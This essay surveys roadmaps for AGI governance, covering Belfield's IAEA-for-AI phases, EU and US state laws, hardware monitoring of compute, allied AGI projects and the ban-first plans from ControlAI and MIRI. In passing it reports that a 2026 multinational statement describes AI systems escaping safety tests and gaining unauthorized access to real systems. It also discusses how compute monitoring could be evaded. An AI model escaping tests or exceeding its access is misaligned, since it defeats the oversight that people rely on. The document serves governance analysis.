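# Roadmaps for building AGI governance: which institutions, mandates and legal powers come first

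## What a roadmap for AI institutions has to specify

An institutional roadmap for artificial intelligence proposes an order for creating governing bodies and giving them powers, with dates, phases or conditions for each step. It usually concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs about as well as people across nearly all intellectual tasks, or superintelligence, AI much more capable than people at nearly all such tasks. Some roadmaps begin with a national regulator and others with talks between governments. Either way, a roadmap has to go beyond a general wish for oversight and specify offices, duties and legal powers that somebody could set up.

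### Terms

Researchers disagree about where AGI begins. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, sets the threshold at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and scores systems from 0 to 100 percent using the kinds of tests psychologists give to people. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, defines AGI more loosely as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task" that humans can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions, arguing that human cognition is not really general and that a definition nobody can measure hardly counts as one. Measurability is the bigger concern for legislators, because a company has to know beforehand whether a rule covers it.

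Lawmakers have tended to regulate frontier models, those among the most capable at a given time, by the amount of computation used to train them, which is easier to measure than capability. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on large developers, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one with broad training data and many possible uses) trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning (*California SB 53*, 2025, archived by AGORA). Such a figure is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which a rule applies. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) supports using a threshold because governments often learn what a model can do only after its training or even its release, whereas a developer knows the planned computation in advance. Computation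 is only a proxy for danger, however, and Belfield concedes that large improvements in algorithms would weaken his case for building institutions around it.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill proposed in the U.S. Congress by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, defines superintelligence as AI that can operate on its own for long periods, match or exceed human performance across most domains, and potentially modify itself in ways that could escape human control. Human-level performance across most domains is close to what other writers call AGI, so the definition includes less capable systems than the word "superintelligence" suggests. The bill's duties, however, apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not they meet this definition.

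### Who writes roadmaps

Academics such as Belfield write some of these roadmaps. The literature review *Advanced AI governance* covers proposals for licensing regimes, temporary or permanent pauses, new domestic regulators, bilateral agreements and international agencies. The Millennium Project, a futures-research organization, surveyed 335 people in 65 countries and drew up 41 possible requirements for global governance for its *Transition from Artificial Narrow (ANI) to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Governance* (2026). Opponents of superintelligence have drafted treaties, including *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), whose appendix sketches one possible path starting from a joint US–Chinese declaration. UN Secretary-General António Guterres raised the possibility of a new global body in July 2023.

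Legislators write sequences into bills, and companies also prefer certain sequences. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, a bulletin on state legislation, reports that OpenAI wants near-identical state laws to serve as the foundation of a national standard, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism". This route starts from rules OpenAI has already endorsed.

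### Four things to fix at every step

A step in a roadmap is usable if a civil servant could begin work from it. The step must name a body, its mandate (the tasks the law assigns to it), its legal powers (what it can require others to do), and a condition for moving to the next step. A mandate is of little use without powers. For example, an office responsible for keeping AI safe but with no right to examine models can only request access to them.

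The Hawley–Blumenthal bill specifies most of this well. The Department of Energy would set up a program within 90 days to test advanced systems and gather data on how likely they are to cause serious incidents. The Secretary of Energy could demand code, training data and model weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and a developer that refused would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The condition for going further is weaker, because Congress could ignore the recommendation for permanent oversight that the Secretary would send it within 360 days.

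Belfield leaves a similar gap. His requirements grow stricter "as AI systems become more capable and associated risks rise", but a regulator could not tell from that wording in which year, or at which test result, to ask for more. A trigger, meaning an event or measurement chosen in advance that brings a rule or power into effect, is more precise. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains one. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, a formal alert from a panel of independent scientists can lead to an official evaluation of a model.

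### The ladder of powers

Powers over a developer range from receiving reports, the least intrusive, to measures that can close the business. Under SB 53 a developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 15 days of discovering it. The office depends on companies to recognize these incidents.

A power to demand information lets the regulator choose the question. The EU has this power over providers of general-purpose models under the European Commission's text of *Article 91*. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million, as Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

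The argument for audits is that a company may describe itself too favorably in its own documents. Illinois was the first US state to require audits of frontier developers. From January 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a large developer must hire an independent party every year to check its compliance with the state's AI safety law and assess its internal controls. Developers still set much of the standard, because auditors check them against the developers' own safety frameworks, as *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out.

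Binding standards take some of that choice away. The European Commission explains that in the EU, providers of the most advanced models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, regardless of their own policies. But the duty is broad, and the Code of Practice that guides companies on how to meet it is voluntary. Meta is the most prominent company that has not signed it.

A stop order ranks higher and forbids a developer to train, use or release a particular model. The European Commission's text of *Article 93* lets the Commission "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power is stronger than the word "request" suggests, because Christoph describes fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover behind it. The text covers a model's availability on the market but does not mention training.

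Licensing, the top rung, forbids an activity until a regulator approves it. It puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to show that a model is safe, whereas a stop order requires the regulator to show that something is wrong. Belfield suggests that regulators might in time approve individual training runs, much as they approve rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill stops just short of licensing. A developer could not deploy a model without taking part in the testing program, but a bad test result would not by itself keep the model off the market.

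A law can bring weaker and stronger powers into force at the same time. The European Commission's powers to demand information, evaluate models and seek a recall all took effect on 2 August 2026.

### Which instrument can create which power

Each step in a roadmap needs a legal basis. In the United States, the quickest is an executive order, a written directive from the president. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide from Congress's research service, describes two limits: an order has legal force only if the Constitution or an act of Congress already gives the president the power, and a later president can revoke it. Both limits have mattered for AI. Belfield (2024) counted Executive Order 14110 among the foundations of frontier regulation, but Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White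 House, 2026), relies on consent. According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, it asks developers for access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before the models go to other trusted partners, and states that it creates no mandatory licensing requirement. The analysis adds that companies may feel they have little choice, because refusing could damage their reputation and bring national-security scrutiny.

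A statute is sturdier, and it can create a body, require private companies to answer to it and penalize those that don't. Any American plan that includes compulsory audits or licensing therefore needs a statute from Congress or a state legislature, unless an existing one already delegates the power.

An agency rule fills in the details of a statute and can go no further than the statute allows. Article 92 of the EU AI Act, for example, leaves the detailed procedure for evaluating models to implementing acts, which the Commission adopts. How tightly drafters limit this kind of power affects how fast a regime can follow the technology. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition to replace the 10²⁶ threshold, but the change would take effect only after Congress enacted a resolution approving it. In California, the Department of Technology must review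 the definition of a frontier model every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

The lightest instrument between governments is a political declaration, such as the Bletchley Declaration from Britain's 2023 AI summit. Governments can agree on one quickly because it isn't legally binding, but that also means it cannot give inspectors the right to enter a building. It may still be useful. Maas (2024), in *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI*, credits bodies that build political consensus with helping to start negotiations on stricter institutions and pressing states to act.

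A treaty binds the states that ratify it, once it has enough ratifications to enter into force, but it seldom binds companies directly. Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, notes that states could implement an AI treaty through domestic law, and would probably have to enforce it even if it placed duties on companies. A treaty right to inspect laboratories would therefore usually need matching domestic statutes. Some treaties are framework conventions, which set general aims, establish a decision-making body, and leave detailed duties to later agreements called protocols. The Council of Europe's AI convention, open for signature since September 2024, takes the framework approach, and *Governance by Design* (2026) criticizes it for creating obligations for states but none for platforms or AI agents. Inspection rights or numerical limits would naturally belong in a protocol,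 though a protocol generally binds only the states that accept it.

### Why the order matters

Some steps in a roadmap produce resources that later steps need, such as qualified auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes two statutes that set criteria for independent verification organizations and require a state registry of AI auditors by January 2029. The audit duty in Illinois starts a year before that deadline, and Christoph calls the pool of evaluators qualified to assess frontier models thin. He finds the same shortage inside the EU's AI Office, which had only a small unit for the riskiest models when it gained its enforcement powers. One report he cites recommends at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

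Early steps can also yield evidence. MIRI, a research institute that warns of extinction risk from AI, welcomes the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), largely because the testing program would give government an institutional base and a better understanding of the technology. The EU began enforcement a year after the duties took effect, and the European Commission used that year to hold technical discussions with companies and build the staff and procedures that enforcement would need. Early agreements can also build consent for broader ones. A 1990 chemical weapons accord between the United States and the Soviet Union included a pledge to work toward a global ban, and Baker traces the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 to it.

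All this favors starting small, but it is not a reason to wait. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) proposes national rules first, then bilateral enforcement through export controls and hardware tracking, and then a treaty. It warns that holding out for the ideal treaty would leave a governance gap while capabilities are growing fastest.

This problem is an instance of the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, regulators face an information problem, because nobody can predict its important uses and effects. By the time those are clear, regulators face a power problem, because the technology is hard to control. Maas explains that by then it is widely used, some groups have a vested interest in it, and officials are used to framing the issue in one way.

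New York's legislature passed an audit requirement for frontier developers, but the provision was dropped after months of negotiation in which industry had heavy influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Illinois then enacted such a requirement despite strong lobbying, so industry resistance does not always succeed or grow over time.

Acting early also carries risk. Maas gives the example of international lawyers who debated a treaty on the center of the Earth in the 1950s. But he also links decades of delay in governing nuclear weapons to the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1940s American proposal for international control of nuclear technology. One way to ease this dilemma is to create the lower powers early, since they supply information, and to write the triggers for stronger powers into law at the same time, before opposition becomes entrenched.

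Whether that works depends on how institutions grow. Belfield expects the first structures to create pressure to close loopholes and harmonize standards. Maas is more wary, because an international body's initial design may determine its long-term success when members cannot always amend it later. The American state laws partly support Belfield's view, since the third state went further than the first two, but a state legislature can amend a statute far more easily than a hundred governments can amend a treaty.

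### An example: "an IAEA for AI"

Politicians and researchers often call for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Baker complained in 2024 that calls for binding international rules stayed abstract and did not spell out which activities states should control. The nuclear comparison does not settle the matter, because Maas lists the IAEA as a model for two different kinds of institution, one that enforces restrictions and one that shares out access to a technology. Belfield's version fills in a good deal. The bare demand leaves open:

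- whether the body is new or part of an existing organization, whether it starts with a few allied states or with everyone, and whether it decides by consensus or by majority;
- whether its mandate covers harmful uses of AI, the training of models or the supply of chips, and whether it also has to share the benefits;
- whether it examines companies itself or only checks that national regulators do so;
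- which powers it has on its first day, whether inspectors may enter a data center over the owner's objection, and whether the body can halt a training run or merely report a breach;
- how a state or a company can appeal against a finding;
- how many ratifications bring it into force, and whether the United States and China must be among them;
- what event or measurement would add to its powers, and who may change a compute threshold once it is out of date.

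## Choosing the order: growing an international agency out of national rules

Belfield answers several of these questions by letting the agency grow out of institutions that already exist. Governments first regulate their own companies, then their testing bodies learn to work together, and eventually an international agency takes over the common standards and sends inspectors. He wrote the plan in September 2024 and posted it in July 2025, so it predates more than two years of relevant events. The plan has four institutions: national regulation, an International AI Agency, a Secure Chips Agreement that would deny advanced chips to states outside the regime, and a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together.

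### National rules

Belfield starts from four duties that he saw emerging in 2024. Developers were to notify the government before a very large training run, describe their security, report large data centers and share the results of safety tests. He numbers the next steps as Phases 1 to 4, but each tightens a different duty, so a government could work on all four at once.

Phase 1 turns notification into a risk assessment. Before training begins, the developer would submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the run is acceptably safe, as nuclear operators already do. It would cover the model's expected capabilities, the protection of information and the plans for testing. Independent assessors would comment on it. Approval by a regulator would come later.

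Phase 2 concerns security. RAND, a US research organization, grades protection against the theft of model weights from level 1 to level 5. According to Belfield, no company had reached level 3 in 2024. That level should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but stopping a state would take a higher one. He doubts that companies will reach the top levels voluntarily. Windowless offices, intrusive background checks and bans on personal devices would slow research and deter recruits, so a company would accept them only if its competitors had to as well.

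In Phase 3, the regulator would look for unreported training runs. Auditors of the largest data centers would receive anonymized usage reports and could send a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responds late may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor would learn only whether the chip is in use, not what it is computing. Runs that break the rules would have to stop, and inspectors might later check chips for tampering.

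In Phase 4, independent testers examine the model during and after training, and the regulator decides whether the developer may release it. If the results are unconvincing, the regulator could demand more tests, further training or stronger safeguards. Throughout, governments could enforce the rules by denying non-compliant developers the huge stock of advanced chips they need.

This foundation did not last in the United States, where the notification duties rested on Executive Order 14110. Trump soon revoked the order and asked agencies to rescind what they had done under it (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025, *Aiming for AI Interoperability*). Belfield also believed governments had settled on a threshold of about 10²⁶ operations, but the EU's is ten times lower, at 10²⁵. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that American, European and British policies have all relied on computation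 figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. Phase 3 has therefore hardly begun.

Phase 4 has gone furthest, though mostly through voluntary agreements. NIST, the US standards agency, describes agreements that let its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate models before public release. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August 2026. The White House did not publish the text, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that leading developers have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. These voluntary arrangements give no official the right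 to block a release.

Europe's rules are firmer but have exceptions. Signatories to the EU Code of Practice must have qualified outsiders assess their models for systemic risk (Future of Life Institute, 2025). They may skip this if a model is already proven comparably safe, or if they cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Few evaluators are qualified, so the second exception could matter a good deal.

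A release gate also requires a body that is free to refuse a release. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Foreign governments have less reason to rely on test results if they suspect that the testing is politically directed, and Belfield's international phases depend on governments relying on one another's results.

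### From shared tests to inspections

The International AI Agency would develop safeguards (here, common standards for safe and secure development), monitor compliance, and promote research and access to AI. The IAEA has the same mix of tasks. Belfield proposes establishing the agency in five phases.

Phase 1 was to take place in 2025. AI safety institutes, government bodies that test frontier models but usually cannot compel anyone, would evaluate the generation of models that includes GPT-5, Gemini 2, Claude 4 and Llama 4. Governments would use the findings on biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI's ability to speed up its own development to judge how serious the danger was. Institutes now test models before release, but developers decide whether to grant access and governments steer the work. NIST says CAISI renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the commerce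 secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, an institute can test the model without anyone's permission. CAISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, and about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. Such a test can inform governments, but it comes too late to determine whether the model should be released.

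The GLM-5.2 assessment also casts doubt on Belfield's economic assumptions. He assumed that computing power would keep driving progress and that costs would soon exclude almost everyone, leaving regulators with five to ten very large companies to watch. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, though that excludes money raised from investors. CAISI placed its model behind the American leaders, but a fairly small company still came close enough to concern a regulator. Belfield also expected one big jump in capability every year or two. Z.ai compared its model with Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, whose version numbers suggest a steadier flow of smaller releases. Regulators would have to decide whether to test again after each one.

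In Phase 2 the institutes were to form a working network. Belfield imagined them sharing data, exchanging staff and specializing. One might concentrate on biological risks and another on the inner workings of models. If the institutes agreed on a test procedure and each country wrote it into its rules, the procedure would in effect be an international standard.

The network now exists and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy, which Belfield listed, are not members. Germany decided to create an institute only in June 2026. One open question, according to Wählisch's *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (2026), is what should happen when the institute's researchers uncover a serious risk.

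In December 2025 the members dropped the word "safety" from the network's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led a joint exercise by network members on how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian government, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The Australian account does not name the United States among the participants, and NIST (2026) says that CAISI will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

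The nearest thing to Belfield's common procedure is the network's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide that members completed around their July 2026 meeting in Seoul. It advises outside evaluators to define exactly what they are measuring, draw out a model's best performance, and check automatic grading against human judgment. But it covers only automated tests, chiefly of capability. It leaves out evaluations of AI agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and tests of how likely a model is to misbehave. It also leaves out how to interpret results, which a regulator deciding on a release would need most. Members have no duty to write any of it into law.

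Phase 3 was to turn summit promises into safeguards. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* reports that 27 governments and the EU committed to developing shared risk thresholds in Seoul in May 2024. Belfield hoped states would all attach the same precautions to a given threshold, such as a minimum level of security. Belfield also hoped a permanent secretariat would continue the work between summits, since each host government otherwise has to provide its own secretariat.

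More than two years later, governments had still not agreed on thresholds. In September 2026 the European Commission and the leaders and ministers of 21 countries called for mandatory testing before release. They also asked UN members to consider a body that would verify compliance and convene states when AI crossed agreed thresholds (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign, and four of the six belong to the network of institutes.

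Belfield valued the summits partly because China attended, though he expected it to stay outside the agency. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that the summits have lost some of that value. The US and Chinese governments have nevertheless opened their own dialogue, which Hiscott and Hendrycks describe in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (2026).

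Monitoring, in Phase 4, begins with checking whether companies have published the safety policies they promised, then comparing those policies with one another and with what independent auditors find. Remote cryptographic monitoring of data centers would follow. No intergovernmental agency has taken on this work. The Future of Life Institute does a little of it unofficially by comparing eight developers' outside testing with the requirements of the EU code, but as a nonprofit it cannot compel companies to hand over documents.

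Phase 5 brings trial inspections of the largest data centers, which would check randomly chosen racks for tampering with the monitoring equipment. Belfield keeps the scope narrow because in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry, worried about trade secrets, lobbied against a protocol for verifying the ban on biological weapons. So far the network of institutes has no mandate that leads toward a right of entry, and it would have to become a different kind of organization to acquire one.

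### An allied project to build AGI

Belfield's fourth institution would reduce the number of projects that need watching. The United States, its allies and leading companies would pool money and chips in one public–private partnership, somewhat like the program that built the F-35 fighter. They would first agree on funding, partners and a site, and commit to buying the next generation of chips. A pilot would then train one frontier model, with risk assessments and tests throughout. If the pilot went well, the partners would build a larger cluster for each new generation and eventually absorb the remaining private and national projects. The last phase would be arms-control-style monitoring to reassure adversaries such as China.

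Private developers would face no formal ban. The partnership would get priority access to advanced chips, and perhaps eventually exclusive access, but companies outside it could still train smaller models or adapt existing ones. Belfield admits that this arrangement might reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one and would concentrate power.

He compares the partnership with private and purely national projects on seven criteria. He ranks it first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resistance to misuse, second on security, and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgments, and he doesn't weight the criteria. Added together, the rankings favor the partnership unless feasibility counts at least four times as much as each other criterion. The United States would make the final decisions, and the allies' main protection would be the threat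 to leave and take their money, talent and chipmaking equipment with them.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives allies more formal protection. Its model is Intelsat, an international organization set up to run communications satellites. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions. Major decisions, such as whether to release model weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founding members. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Each country would hold part of the encrypted weights, and its leaders would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centers.

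Belfield's partnership would gain a monopoly only after a successful pilot, whereas members of Forethought's Intelsat plan would agree from the start to stop frontier training outside the project. That makes the Intelsat plan harder to start, and its author expects a chance to do so mainly if some event suddenly changes political opinion. Belfield thought that training costs of hundreds of billions of dollars might push companies to work with governments. As of December 2026, the leading developers still train their models separately.

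### Three layers, and which tools are ready

Belfield's phases depend on engineers having the monitoring tools ready when diplomats need them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* tests this assumption by rating 20 mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". It then sorts the main ones into three layers, each meant to support the next.

| Layer | Model | Main tools | Readiness |
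|---|---|---|---|
| National regulation | Rules against money laundering | Cloud providers' usage records, software that recognizes AI training, identity checks on customers, refusal of service | Mostly deployable now; identity checks are near-term |
| Bilateral enforcement | US chip export controls | Export controls, limits on chipmaking equipment, chip location tracking, remote disabling | Export controls are in force; software-based tracking is near-term; remote disabling needs research |
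| Multilateral verification | The IAEA and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Physical inspection, counters inside chips, cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, hardware off-switches | Inspection is deployable now; the other tools need research |

Software that recognizes AI training is "deployable" only with a caveat. It has reached 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, but in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested it against a customer who disguises the work. Location tracking looks more robust, because it times a chip's replies to known servers and no signal travels faster than light. By one estimate, setting it up and maintaining it would cost less than $1 million over several years.

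The ratings conflict with part of Belfield's order. He places remote cryptographic monitoring before visits by inspectors because visits are politically harder. But visits are technically easier. Inspectors could enter a data center today, while most of the cryptographic tools lack working prototypes suited to the task. Small trial inspections among willing allies could therefore come earlier than he suggests.

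The treaty layer comes last politically, but its research has to start first because the on-chip tools have long lead times. Chip designers would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts the total at six to eight years or more, so work that began in 2026 would produce results between 2032 and 2034 at best. The leverage to make manufacturers install the tools depends on a handful of companies dominating advanced chipmaking, and the paper's estimates of when that leverage will erode range from about 2032 to about 2036. The paper recommends that governments fund the research now without passing laws that presuppose the results.

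The roadmap by Faveri and colleagues, a 60-month plan for making national AI rules compatible, handles overlap between stages more explicitly. Pilot projects start in month 12, before the first phase ends in month 18, and verification systems start in month 24 while the pilots continue. Belfield gives almost no dates after 2025, so a government cannot tell whether it is behind schedule.

### Why a weak first step might lead to a stronger one

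Both incremental plans rest on the theory of policy sequencing, which political scientists and economists have developed most fully for climate policy. The theory holds that a government that cannot pass a strict measure today can choose an easier one that weakens the obstacles to passing the strict one later. Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2018), in *Sequencing to ratchet up climate policy stringency*, use the cases of Germany and California and identify four kinds of obstacle: high costs, opposition from those who stand to lose, weak institutions, and the fear that other countries will free-ride.

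Germany began in 2000 by guaranteeing generous prices for renewable power, which helped make solar panels cheaper and created companies and owners with a stake in the transition. In 2021 it put a price on carbon from heating and transport fuels. California required utilities to buy renewable electricity from 2002. A decade later it introduced a carbon market, run by an air-quality agency that had long regulated polluters. In both places the early measure relied on officials who could carry it out, and it made the later measure cheaper and gave it supporters.

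The same process can entrench a poor policy. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017), in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization*, warn that early beneficiaries may capture excessive profits and that policies can become hard to change. In 2005, Congress required biofuel to be blended into gasoline. Corn growers strongly defend the requirement because they benefit from it and not from a stricter climate policy. The federal gasoline tax has stayed at 18.4 cents a gallon since 1993 because Congress neither linked it to inflation nor set a date for raising it. The EU's carbon market also began badly in 2005, with so many permits that their price fell almost to zero. But the EU had divided the scheme into trading periods with new rules for each, and it tightened the limits over time.

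The comparison suggests two conditions for AI. The people who gain from a first step must also gain from the next, and the law should set a date or trigger for revising the rules. Audit requirements partly meet the first condition, since they create a profession that would gain from broader audits. Large developers are less dependable allies. They may welcome uniform rules because these save them from satisfying a dozen regulators, but that is a reason to support mild uniform rules rather than strict ones.

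Costs are a bigger difference. Climate policy could promote a substitute, and giving up coal became easier as solar panels became cheaper. Testing may become cheaper and security more routine, but a developer that must delay its best model has no equally profitable product to sell instead. The German sequence also took about two decades. Policy sequencing is therefore a good argument for setting up testing bodies and audits early, but a much weaker one for expecting them to grow into licensing without a fixed trigger.

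### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

Belfield responds to three objections to an IAEA for AI. The first is that governments today do not agree on the scale and nature of the challenge from AI, as the IAEA's founders did about nuclear technology in 1957. He replies that the main states already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that evaluations will provide evidence on the remaining questions.

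The evidence has indeed grown. The September 2026 statement describes AI systems that escaped safety tests and gained unauthorized access to real-world systems. But the two leading AI powers did not sign it, and the US government chose a voluntary framework to address hacking, one of the same dangers. Belfield's reply covers only governments' shared worry, which doesn't guarantee that they will agree on an institution.

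The second objection is that AI is intangible software, whereas inspectors can weigh and count uranium. Belfield answers that training a model takes physical resources, even if the trained model may be intangible. He estimates that by 2030 the largest training run could need tens of millions of advanced chips and five gigawatts of electricity, as much as the largest nuclear plants produce. The AI chip supply chain is also narrower than the nuclear one. Many steps in making AI chips involve one to three companies, while sensitive nuclear goods have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

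This is his best reply, and it works for the first training of a frontier model in a large data center, but less well afterward. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* observes that chips, unlike nuclear material, give off no radiation for border guards to detect, and that anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them. Developers can also transfer a large model's abilities to a smaller one, or improve a finished model with less than 1 percent of the original computation. Startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. It is uncertain whether that method can keep up with the frontier, but it could make training harder to detect, and the comparison depends on training being visible. An agency that watched only training would miss much of this, so it would also have to supervise released models.

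The third objection is that the IAEA has failed. Belfield says that most assessments credit it with building consensus on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and detecting violations, and that 178 countries belong to it. Membership shows acceptance more than effectiveness. The agency relies on the consent of states and cannot switch off a reactor. An AI agency modeled on the IAEA would have the same limit, which is partly why Belfield wants to back it with control over chips.

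Time is a harder problem, as Belfield's own account of the IAEA shows. The agency's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and the model agreement for its inspections came thirteen years after its founding. Belfield presents this as encouraging because a modest agency became an intrusive one. But he also forecasts a 10,000-fold increase in training computation between GPT-4 and 2030. If he is right about both, an agency developing at the IAEA's pace would still be working out its inspection rules long after the models it was meant to inspect had arrived.

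## Choosing the order: halting dangerous development first

An agency that grew as slowly as the IAEA could arrive too late, so some roadmaps reverse the order. Governments would first forbid the most dangerous kinds of development, then use the time gained to build permanent institutions.

The idea took shape in 2023. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered a draft text for a worldwide moratorium. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed one multinational laboratory as the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. They did not address how states might agree to this or how to enforce it. Two later plans go into more detail.

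### A Narrow Path

Staff of the campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* (2024) in October 2024. Their target is at least 20 years without superintelligence.

Phase 0, "Safety", consists of laws and institutions that countries should adopt immediately. *Critique of The Narrow Path* (2024) lists four aims: no AI that improves other AI, no AI that can break out of its environment, no "unbounded" AI (systems whose limits nobody can predict), and a cap on general intelligence so that no system becomes superhuman. Each country would have a regulator with some independence from politicians. Developers would need a license for models above a certain size and a valid safety case before release. The regulator could stop a training run, permanently revoke a license, prosecute individuals and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets.

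So banning first still requires institutions. Phase 0 needs a licensing authority with harsher powers than Belfield's regulator would have even in his later phases. Legislators would have to create it without the auditors and test results that weaker measures produce.

Phase 1, "Stability", adds a treaty and international institutions so that the national bans hold despite rivalry between states and secret work by governments or private groups. It includes GUARD, a joint global project on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. Phase 2, "Flourishing", is mainly a research program. Scientists would learn to measure intelligence, and engineers would learn to build systems that are safe by design, until people could develop transformative AI under human control.

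The gap between Phases 0 and 1 is awkward because a country that acts immediately has no assurance yet that its rivals will do the same. ControlAI's leaders, Leahy and Alfour, have since addressed this in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*. They argue that a country should ban superintelligence on its own but limit "precursors", such as computing power, only through agreements that take effect once enough states have joined. They call a purely American ban on new data centers unilateral disarmament.

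A ban on superintelligence alone is easier to enact first, but it is also much less effective, because inspectors would have little to check until somebody had nearly built one. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, published on the companion site to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concludes that preventing superintelligence amounts to stopping AI research and development altogether, since nobody knows where the critical thresholds lie.

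Phase 0 would also be more disruptive now than in 2024. *Critique of The Narrow Path* had already described Phase 0's aims as costly and the necessary measures as unpopular. Leahy and Alfour now observe that AI systems do most software development tasks. A rule against AI improving AI, if read literally, would therefore interrupt ordinary work at every leading developer.

The demand for independent regulators raises a different problem in China, where even the civil nuclear regulators belong to ministries led by the Communist Party. But those regulators work alongside IAEA inspectors, so outside verification might make up for some of the missing independence.

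### The MIRI agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes starting with the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, which would form an Executive Council. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, verify how their owners use them and update the technical limits. Other states could join, and the council could admit new members, but only the council could amend the agreement.

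An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, proposed a council more like a United Nations body. Five of its 15 seats went to the permanent members of the Security Council and ten to elected states, and it made most decisions by majority. MIRI later gave up that broad representation for speed, since two governments can change a rule faster than fifteen.

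A drawback of this exchange is that either government could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement explains that the council acts by unanimous consensus and that its tasks include approving challenge inspections, which happen at short notice. Both governments would keep watching each other with their own intelligence services, which partly compensates for this, but those services have no right to enter the sites.

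The rules for training depend on the amount of computation:

| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports its code, data and planned computation; American and Chinese inspectors must both approve; the technical body monitors the run and can pause it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, with possible exceptions for specialized safety or medical models |
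| Post-training (further training of a finished model) above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |

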